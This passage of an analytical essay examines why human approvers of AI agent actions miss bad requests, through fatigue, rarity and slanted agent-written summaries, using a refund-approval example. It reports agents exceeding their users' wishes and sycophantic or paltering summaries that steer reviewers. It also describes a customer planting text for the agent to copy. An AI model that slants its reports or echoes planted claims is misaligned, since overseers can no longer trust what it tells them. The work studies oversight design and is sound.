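At least about two thirds of the 910 misses must also have happened within the first 50 prompts. The overall miss rate of 13.6% is so close to the early rate that at most about 30% of the testers can have met the dangerous command later than that.

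Repetition could still explain some of the early misses if testers brought habits from elsewhere. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on designing approvals for agents, cites 2010 research by Böhme and Köpsell in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. A professional tester has presumably dismissed many such dialogs. Other testers may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared what happened to a computer that wasn't theirs.

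The fall from 17% to 5% is uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The study's percentages don't apply to refunds, because permission prompts interrupt a developer's own work and can arrive seconds apart, whereas a refund approver's job is to review requests, and reaching the fiftieth takes more than four hours. The study is still a reason to check how many bad requests approvers catch early in the day before blaming fatigue for a low catch rate, since breaks won't solve the problem if approvers already miss most of them then.

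Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to explain why an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, and reported that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had been more cautious in its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It also warned against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The later study can't show how the check compares with careful approvers, because the people in it mostly clicked through the prompts.

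### Permission prompts in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. A 3% rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The careful approver described earlier rejects only 2.5% of requests and still stops three quarters of the bad ones.

The figure for plans shows that users do object when they have a view on the request. But they can reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach. Part of the gap between 3% and 39% therefore reflects how often users have anything to object to, and attention may explain only the rest.

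Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Refund approvers usually can't disable approval requests, but those who can approve a whole page of them with one click have much the same option.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission prompts and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. Almost half said they read requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the true level of care is probably lower.

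The interviews partly support each explanation. One developer noticed that the agent was "asking for similar permissions" and stopped caring, which fits both habituation and learned expectation. Another found it exhausting to read and approve every request, which is consistent with depletion. The same developer became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. That points to expectation, because reading a story doesn't relieve fatigue or change how the prompts look. Others blamed deadlines, which are unrelated to repetition.

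In the survey, 63.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at unexpected requests. This is sensible with coding agents, which sometimes do strange things, but it protects less against bad refunds because a customer making a false claim will usually try to make it look ordinary.

People don't necessarily read prompts more closely when there are fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised an agent that sometimes exceeded its instructions. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. When a model screened the actions first and passed on only some, people approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions that reached them. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the shorter list made people more attentive. They may have assumed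 that the model had already removed the dangerous actions. The retailer's approvers could assume the same if they knew that a fraud filter had checked every request first.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do, so even an alert user might have approved it. These reports can't show how often review fails, because people don't report the prompts that work.

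### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospitals and clinics have a longer record of people clicking through computer prompts. Prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and in published studies doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) investigated why in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, which held about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

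If habituation were the main cause, clinicians would respond well to a new reminder at first and then gradually ignore it. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found this pattern in only one, for flu vaccination. Responses to that reminder probably declined because some patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The number of patients and visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to their responses. This is weak evidence against depletion, since a yearly total can't show whether clinicians tire during an afternoon.

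Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so three more would correspond to a drop of about two thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 87.9% of its repeats. Ancker and colleagues attribute the pattern to overload combined with many uninformative alerts. Clinicians may also have learned that repeats rarely contain anything new.

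The evidence isn't decisive, because the study compares different clinicians and didn't examine which overrides were mistakes. Doctors often have good reasons to override an alert, such as when the patient has tolerated the drug for years. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, consistent with habituation. On balance, removing uninformative requests seems more likely to help than redesigning the screen to look new. For the retailer, this is another reason to attach a refiled claim to its earlier refusal instead of sending it through as a new request.

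Asking approvers whether they feel tired may not reveal that their attention has fallen. A participant in the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff where they worked felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. An approver who no longer reads the files could likewise report a comfortable workload.

### 711 warnings in one pop-up

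Too many warnings at once can make a control fail, even without long repetition. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth 58 million dollars, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth 444 billion dollars. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the firm.

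According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the system responded with a single pop-up that listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The other 646 were soft warnings, and the trader overrode them all with one click, without scrolling through the list. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up showed the remaining total of about $196 billion for final confirmation, and the trader clicked "OK". Other controls suspended most of what was left, but Citigroup sold shares worth $1.4 billion and lost $48 million before the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later.

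The second pop-up showed the right total in a short table, so the length of the first list can't fully explain why the trader missed the error. The trader had just checked another field, which showed minus 58,000,000 because a price feed was down, and that figure looked like the intended amount. Someone who already believes an order is correct has little reason to study a confirmation. The trader found the mistake only in a separate risk system, where the figure was far from what they expected.

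The case is a weak parallel to sign-off because the trader was confirming their own order. The notices also don't show that repeated exposure had made the trader careless. The lesson for the retailer is mostly about design. If fifty claims arrive together, a list with an "approve all" button makes it easy to click through them as the trader did. A cap would still work, as the hard blocks did at Citigroup.

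### Whether tired people approve or refuse

The best-known study of tired decision-makers found that they approved less, unlike the reviewers discussed so far, who let more through. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by its end, and about 65% again after a food break. The researchers suggested that judges tired by repeated rulings chose the easier option of leaving things as they were.

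Critics soon pointed out that the order of the cases wasn't random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, argued that because favourable rulings take longer, judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break will produce part of the decline even if they aren't tired. The size of the original effect is hard to believe, and at least some of it probably comes from scheduling.

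One account of why people tire is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource that earlier effort uses up. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested it in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Vohs and colleagues (2021) found much the same in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 people. These results undermine the theory, but the experiments used short laboratory tasks, so they provide little evidence about an approver in the tenth hour of a shift.

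Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the Cost of Decision Fatigue*, studied loan decisions, which are closer to refund decisions. Across 26,501 applications, a bank's credit officers approved fewer around midday than early or late in the day. Baer and Schnall estimated that the bank would have collected about $509,000 more in one month if officers had decided every case as they did in the early morning. The study is observational, so the midday applications may have differed in ways the data don't show. If fatigue was the cause, it made officers reject too many applications.

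These results are compatible with those from coding agents if tired people choose whichever answer takes the least effort and carries the least personal risk. A parole judge who releases nobody can't be blamed for a released prisoner's new crime. A loan officer may be blamed for approving a bad loan, but probably not for rejecting a good one. By contrast, a developer who refuses a command delays their own work, so approving is easier.

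For most approvers, approving a refund is easier than refusing it. The agent has already recommended it, one click completes it, and a refusal often requires a written reason and may bring an angry customer back. Fatigue should therefore usually push approvers towards approval. A firm can unintentionally reverse this, for instance by questioning approvers about every bad refund but never about wrong refusals, or by letting unanswered requests lapse. Tired approvers may also put off deciding by asking for another photo.

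Whether fatigue makes reviewers refuse more or approve more affects the retailer's costs, because a one-percentage-point rise in wrong refusals costs far more than an equal fall in the catch rate. A firm that watches for fatigue should therefore track both rates over the course of a shift.

### When more review makes a system less safe

If attention falls as requests accumulate, sending more of them to a person could eventually let more bad ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A program called a guard gives each of 125 actions by a coding agent a risk score. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to a human reviewer whose reliability is

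r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is their capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to C requests. After that, reliability falls with each request by the slope, set at 2 percentage points, until it reaches a floor r_min of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches 50% of dangerous actions at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

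An intermediate threshold for human review works best, because a low one sends nearly every action to a reviewer, who soon tires, and a high one lets dangerous actions past the guard without review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
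| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed curve. Nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers, so the simulation shows only what would happen if people tired in this way. The simulated reviewer never errs while fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on. The set of actions is small and deliberately difficult, and two thirds of them are labelled dangerous.

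The same curve gives a less dramatic result for refunds. Suppose each of the retailer's approvers has a capacity of 40 requests and recovers fully overnight. With a 50-dollar limit, each handles 120 requests a day and catches about 60% of the bad ones, so the team stops bad refunds worth about 1,075 dollars. With a 143-dollar limit, each handles only the 40 largest requests and catches every bad one among them. The team then stops about 1,160 dollars' worth with a third of the reviews.

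This small loss from the extra reviews depends on the order of the queue. If approvers took the largest requests first, they would reach the small ones only after their attention had begun to fall. Reviewing all 600 would then stop about 1,410 dollars in bad refunds, more than reviewing the 200 largest alone. The additional 400 reviews would still lose money, because they would cost 800 dollars and stop about 250 dollars in bad refunds.

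## The low-prevalence effect: why rare bad requests are missed

Even a rested approver who starts with the largest requests may miss bad ones because they are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which is called the low-prevalence effect. It depends on how often a file turns out to be bad, unlike approval fatigue, which depends on how many files the approver has already read.

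### Experiments with rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Radiologists missed 12% of cancers when half of the cases had cancer and 30% in the clinic, where cancer is rare, according to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011). The cases were harder than usual, so these are not everyday miss rates. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners also miss rare targets.

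In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff objected that many of these misses are slips, in which people notice the target but are so used to answering "no" that they press the wrong key. They had twenty volunteers look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. A false alarm, reporting a tool that isn't there, corresponds to a wrong refusal.

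| Share of pictures with a tool | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools missed, no corrections allowed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| False alarms, no corrections allowed | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Tools missed, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Before making corrections, people in the second group missed 27% of tools at the lowest prevalence, about as many as the first group. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity makes no difference once people can fix their slips. But each group had only ten people, who each saw 20 tools at the lowest prevalence, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real rise in the miss rate from 4% to 10%.

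Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with an experiment in which people searched simulated luggage. People still missed rare targets more often, even when they had to slow down and could correct their answers. Slips therefore seem to explain much of the effect in quick, simple searches but less of it in cluttered ones. An approver who spends four minutes on a file will rarely slip, but one who clicks through requests in seconds might. The retailer could guard against slips by holding each approved refund for a minute and offering an undo button.

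### Remedies that did not work

Wolfe and a larger group had already tried seven changes to the task in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, these included having two people search together, forcing slower answers, and mixing common targets with rare ones. Only short bursts with many targets and feedback improved the detection of rare targets, and these also increased false alarms.

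*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several later attempts that also failed, including using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. One group of researchers eliminated the effect by asking people which item most resembled the target, but this produces a suspect in every picture. When other researchers also asked whether the suspect really was a target, the effect came back.

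A memo telling approvers to stay alert probably won't help much either. Fleck and Mitroff told people to resist answering "no" automatically, and those who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest tools. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe says people have little voluntary control over this behaviour.

### How suspicious an approver should be

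Signal detection theory helps explain why the effect is so hard to eliminate. Suppose the approver feels some level of suspicion after reading a file. Bad requests arouse more suspicion than good ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime") and measures how well the approver can tell good requests from bad ones.

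The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the approver refuses, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. Raising it means fewer wrong refusals and more misses.

As shown earlier, refusing is worthwhile when the evidence is at least (K / L) × (1 − p) / p times as common among bad requests as among good ones (L is the loss from a bad refund, K the cost of a wrong refusal). If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a suspicion level of x is e^(d′x) times as common among bad requests. Setting the two expressions equal gives the best criterion:

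c = ln[(K / L) × (1 − p) / p] / d′

The approver then misses a share Φ(c − d′/2) of bad requests and refuses a share Φ(−c − d′/2) of good ones, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table shows an ideal approver with a d′ of 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss compared with a wrong refusal | Best criterion | Bad requests missed | Good requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
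| 50% | Equal | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2% | Equal | 1.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 3.75 times (150 dollars against 40) | 1.29 | 61% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 20 times | 0.45 | 29% | 7% |

The approver is equally skilled and attentive in every row. In the second row, missing 83% of bad requests is the best policy, because catching more would mean refusing too many good ones. This approver misjudges 1.8% of requests, hardly better than the 2% for someone who approves everything. In the last row, the approver stops 8 or 9 bad requests a day but wrongly refuses 43 good ones.

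Missing some bad requests is therefore a rational response to their rarity and the consequences of each kind of error. But approvers respond to the consequences they face, which may differ from the retailer's. If an angry customer causes an approver as much trouble as a missed bad request, the approver will behave as in the second row, although the third row fits the retailer's losses. That costs the retailer about 160 dollars a day. Changing the incentives may only partly fix this. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but prevalence still affected people's searches more strongly than reward did.

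Better evidence, such as links to the payment record and the courier's scans, would save more by raising d′. At the retailer's costs, raising d′ from 2 to 3 would save about 680 dollars a day if the approver then used the best criterion. The careful approver described earlier, who stops 75% of bad requests and refuses 1% of good ones, has a d′ of about 3.

People behave roughly as the theory predicts. The rates for Fleck and Mitroff's first group imply a d′ of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, so people could tell tools from other objects equally well at each. As tools became rarer, their criterion rose about three quarters as much as an ideal searcher's would have. Both estimates are rough because people made only four to seven false alarms at each prevalence.

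Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on d′. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may mean that researchers published striking results more readily and that the true average shift is smaller.

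### Stopping early and not paying attention

Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, name three ways rarity can cause misses: people stop searching too soon, shift their criterion, or press the wrong key. An approver stops too soon if they never open the customer's photo. If they notice that it shows a different grinder but don't find this suspicious enough to refuse, their criterion is high.

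Early stopping is common in visual search. Becker and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they looked for rare letters and found that people had never looked at the target in more than half of the misses under ordinary conditions. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, in more than a third of radiologists' misses, they did not look closely at the area around the cancer. The cause may depend on the task, though. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes that early stopping explains the effect in dynamic displays.

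Inattention is another possible cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets. If that conclusion is right, some misses that seem to reflect a considered criterion may instead happen because people are thinking about something else.

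A firm can partly separate these causes by measuring wrong refusals as well as misses. Suppose the careful approver's catch rate halves from 75% to 37.5%. If the approver is approving half of the files unread, wrong refusals should also halve, from 6 a day to 3. If the approver still reads every file but needs more suspicion to refuse, wrong refusals should fall much further, to about one every four days. The firm could detect skipped files more directly by logging which documents the approver opens. Raising the stakes for missing a bad request might help an approver who needs too much suspicion to refuse, but one whose mind wanders may need a break or a different task.

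### How far searching images resembles reading a refund file

Approving refunds resembles screening in some ways. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on, unlike the brief signals in older watchkeeping experiments. A refund file also stays open. Both tasks involve long runs of harmless cases, and checking a delivery record for one wrong date is a kind of search.

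Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers answered in under 3 seconds on average, and they give 3 to 5 seconds for a bag at the airport and 30 to 90 seconds for an X-ray scan. A refund review is much slower, at 4 minutes. Bad refund requests also differ in that often nothing in the file looks wrong by itself. The customer's message and the card company's payment may each seem ordinary, and the approver has to put them together to see that the firm would be paying twice.

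Experiments in which people judge one thing at a time are closer to this part of the job, but their results are less consistent. Caruso and colleagues describe a face-matching study in which people missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they were told after each answer whether they were right. In some classification tasks without such feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count borderline cases as part of the rare category.

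Refund approvers seldom learn whether an approval was right, so they might start refusing borderline claims they used to approve as bad requests become rarer. This could be worse for the retailer than missing more bad requests.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the effect in a simulated email job and found that rare attacks were more likely to get through. Checking email is closer to reviewing refunds than reading X-rays is, although an email's warning sign is often in one place, such as a strange link.

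Recent studies of people checking AI output provide less evidence about the effect of rarity. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, but no comparison group saw more dangerous commands. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, wrong figures were common, yet workers missed most of those that broke the rules for valid figures, so high prevalence doesn't help much when people can't recognise the error.

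### What happens when the agent improves

A more accurate agent proposes fewer bad refunds, so its approvers see fewer of them and may catch a smaller share. The table shows this for an ideal approver with a d′ of 3 and the retailer's usual costs, assuming the queue stays at 600 requests a day.

| Share of requests that are bad | Bad requests a day | Catch rate | Stopped | Paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
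| 2% | 12 | 74% | 8.9 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 6 | 66% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5% | 3 | 57% | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The retailer still benefits from the better agent, because it pays fewer bad refunds. But the approvers contribute much less for the same 1,200 dollars a day. Leaving wrong refusals aside, the break-even amount for a review rises from about 135 dollars at 2% to about 700 at 0.5%. With an unchanged catch rate it would have risen only to about 540. (This assumes that approvers are equally suspicious of all amounts. Ideal ones would be more suspicious of large refunds.)

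Real catch rates could fall further than the table suggests. An improved agent probably stops making obvious mistakes first, so the bad requests that remain may be harder to recognise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a phone game in which players look for banned items in X-rayed bags. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see, but the result suggests that approvers who are good at spotting familiar tricks could still miss unusual ones.

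The lower catch rate matters most if the agent suddenly gets worse, for example after a software update. Suppose the share of bad requests jumps from 0.5% back to 2% while approvers keep the criterion they have got used to. They would stop about 7 of the day's 12 bad requests instead of 9. Sawyer and Hancock consider a hostile version, in which an attacker keeps attacks rare to make the human operator less alert.

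### Sorting requests by risk

The retailer could raise prevalence by sending approvers a smaller set of riskier requests. Suppose a filter selects 100 of the 600 requests, including 8 of the 12 bad ones. At 8% prevalence, an ideal approver with a d′ of 3 catches 87% of the bad requests and wrongly refuses 3% of the good ones. After the cost of reviews and wrong refusals, the retailer gains about 730 dollars a day. If approvers review all 600, they stop two more bad requests, but the retailer loses about 85 dollars a day.

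Good requests that the filter flags also look suspicious, so approvers may find it harder to tell them from bad ones. If d′ falls to 2 within the flagged group, the gain shrinks to about 385 dollars a day, which is still much better than reviewing everything.

Approvers also need to know that the flagged requests are riskier. In the experiment on permission policies described earlier, people who saw only the actions a model had passed on to them were no better at stopping the harmful ones. The retailer could tell its approvers how many of last month's flagged requests turned out to be bad.

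Very high prevalence causes the opposite error, false alarms. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier on Security, 2010) quotes an experiment in which false alarms rose when 98% of simulated bags contained a target. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only suspicious claims may come to distrust every customer.

### Feedback and practice with many bad cases

Telling approvers after every decision whether they were right could make the problem worse. At 2% prevalence, nearly all the feedback would confirm that approving was correct. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each answer was associated with a larger shift towards answering "no target". Feedback summarised after a block of answers showed no reliable effect, but all the evidence on such summaries came from one publication.

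Feedback that draws attention to misses may work better. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* finds that misleading people about their performance can help. A firm shouldn't lie to its staff, but it can draw attention to misses by showing approvers real bad refunds that they approved last month. Such feedback can go too far, though. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people report too many cancers.

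Short periods of practice have the best experimental support. Becker and colleagues confirmed the 2007 result with 52 students. A 50-picture practice block with feedback, in which half the pictures were targets, improved their detection of rare targets in the rest of the task. Scattering known targets among the ordinary pictures worked about as well for another 50 students, which is relevant to planting test cases in a refund queue. False alarms didn't rise measurably, unlike in 2007. Airport screeners in an experiment also found more threats while threats were common. The improvement lasted when threats became rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

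At the retailer, ten practice cases per approver each morning, half of them bad, would take 40 minutes and cost 100 dollars a day for all five. The practice would pay for itself if the catch rate rose by 6 percentage points and wrong refusals stayed the same. In the eye-tracking experiment, scattered known targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. A similar increase at the retailer would be worth about 137 dollars a day, but a rise of half a percentage point in wrong refusals would wipe out the gain. Practice that mainly makes approvers more suspicious is therefore useful only if they were previously too lenient, given the firm's costs.

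The practice cases also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues asked people to look for two letters but gave them known examples of only one, detection of the other didn't improve. An approver who practises on photos of the wrong product may get better at spotting those without getting better at noticing that the card company has already refunded the customer. The retailer would have to keep adding recent cases of every known kind, and practice would probably do little against a trick that nobody at the firm has seen yet.

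## Case summaries written by the agent that is asking

Even a well-trained approver can recognise a bad request only if the case summary shows what is wrong with it. In many systems, the agent that proposes the refund also writes the summary, so it chooses which evidence the approver sees.

### Why approvers read a summary

A chat about a refund can easily run to 900 words. At 240 words a minute, an approver needs almost 4 minutes to read it, which is as long as a whole review takes at the retailer. The approver still has to open the order and payment records. A 60-word summary takes 15 seconds to read. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same difficulty with agents in general, which produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can review them.

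Economists study such arrangements as information design, in which a sender chooses what to reveal in order to influence a receiver's decision. A perfectly rational receiver would allow for the sender's interests, but as *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) points out, people also respond to how information is phrased. If a summary doesn't mention earlier claims, even a rational approver couldn't tell from it whether the customer had made none or the agent had left them out. An approver who assumed the worst about every gap would turn down many honest customers.

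A summary can be slanted without anyone intending it. The software requests the summary after the agent has proposed the refund, so the agent will most likely list reasons for paying.

### Steering without a false statement

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term paltering for literally true statements that mislead. Its example is a pitch that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. A refund summary can mislead in the same way by leaving out the customer's earlier claims.

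The order of facts in a summary also matters, because a busy approver may stop reading once the case seems clear. A summary can also present a claim as fact by dropping "the customer says" from "the customer says the grinder arrived cracked". The shorter sentence may be true, but the approver can no longer tell that nobody has checked it.

A confident recommendation such as "clearly eligible, refund in full" can hide how close the case was. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person. The approval form can also influence the reviewer. If it opens with $160 already entered and "approve" selected, agreeing takes one click, while any other decision takes several.

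Suppose the grinder's owner first wrote that the machine had stopped working. The agent explained that customers must return faulty goods, but that the shop refunds transit damage without a return. The customer then said the grinder had arrived cracked. Their photo shows a crack but no serial number, and they didn't answer a request for a second photo. The chat took place 19 days after delivery, and the shop accepts damage reports for 30 days. The customer has placed 41 orders since 2019 and has reported broken goods three times since spring. Both of these summaries are accurate:

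> A. The customer has been with us since 2019 and has placed 41 orders. They say the grinder arrived cracked, and a photo shows the crack. They reported it within the 30-day limit. Policy allows a refund without a return for transit damage. I recommend a refund of 160 dollars.

> B. This is the customer's fourth damage report since spring. The customer first said the grinder had stopped working, and said it had arrived cracked only after hearing that transit damage needs no return. The customer reported the damage 19 days after delivery. The photo shows a crack but no serial number, and the customer did not send the second photo requested. I recommend refusing the claim.

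| What differs | Summary A | Summary B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | 41 orders | Fourth damage report |
| Left out | Earlier reports, changed story, missing second photo | Order history, 30-day limit |
| Timing of the report | "Within the 30-day limit" | "19 days after delivery" |
| Customer's account | Final version only | Both versions, in order |
| Recommendation | Refund | Refuse |

Approvers who reason correctly could reach opposite decisions depending on which summary they read. Suppose a long order history is half as common among bad requests as among good ones, three earlier reports and a missing second photo are each twice as common, and a changed story is four times as common. (These ratios are invented, and I treat the facts as independent.) If 2% of all requests are bad, summary A implies a 1% chance that this one is bad, and summary B implies 25%. If wrongly paying costs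 the retailer $160 and wrongly refusing costs it $40, it should refuse when the chance is above 20%. The full record implies 14%, so the retailer should pay. Summary A, the favorable one, happens to lead to the right decision here, while summary B leads the approver to refuse a customer whose claim is probably valid.

Framing can shift decisions without any false information. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 336 people, who decided how to change US defence spending while using either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the question around particular values. The framed versions changed participants' budget choices, although some people whose values conflicted with the frame became firmer in their original view. Refund approvers probably have weaker convictions about refunding a grinder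 than people have about defence spending, so they may resist framing less.

### How a customer's story becomes the agent's

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a language model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. Training on human preferences can strengthen this tendency, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. A refund agent is usually given only the customer's perspective, and *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the prompt presented.

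Suppose a customer says four times that the courier crushed the box, and the agent accepts this and proposes a refund. The agent writes its summary from a chat that contains the customer's repeated claim, its own sympathetic replies and nothing from the courier. The approver reads "parcel crushed in transit" in the shop's neutral style and can't tell that the customer is the only source. A dishonest customer could even put a sentence in the chat for the agent to copy into the summary, such as "your colleague already confirmed the damage".

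Liang and colleagues measured how much more often a small model made unsupported claims after being trained for user satisfaction. The model acted as a shopping assistant and told users whether a product had a feature they wanted. When it had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The training seems to have changed what the model claimed much more than what it internally represented as true.

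A commercial refund agent is unlikely to be this bad, because the experiment used a model with only 8 billion parameters and rewarded immediate satisfaction. But a firm that judges its agent mainly by customer ratings creates a similar incentive. The agent might write that a photo "confirms transit damage" when the photo shows only a crack.

Repetition may also give false claims extra weight. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries of Amazon reviews over-represent fake ones, because fake reviews resemble one another and the summaries pick out common themes. Their evidence is indirect, since they compare products that are more likely to have fake reviews with products that are less likely to have them.

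### How often summaries change the picture

I found no measurements of refund summaries, so the closest evidence comes from product reviews and news interviews. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, report that language models changed the sentiment of the original text in 26.42% of summaries and gave too much weight to its beginning in 10.12%. They also say people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a summary than the original review.

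According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. The difference of 32 percentage points is easy to misread because the researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive.

Such reversals were rare in an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), where only 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries of Amazon reviews turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral. Another language model judged the sentiment, so some of the counted changes may be its errors. The purchase experiment therefore shows that a badly distorted summary can change a reader's decision, but not that a typical summary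 does.

AI summaries may be most distorted in the cases where accuracy matters most. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on AI summaries of hotel reviews, reports that summaries inflated sentiment more for poorly rated hotels and for hotels with few reviews. This could partly be a ceiling effect, since a summary can't make a five-star hotel look much better. If refund summaries follow the same pattern, they will make the weakest claims look stronger by the largest margin.

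### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A summary that supports a recommendation is a kind of explanation, and researchers have long hoped that explanations would help people notice a machine's errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 online workers. The workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as people working alone.

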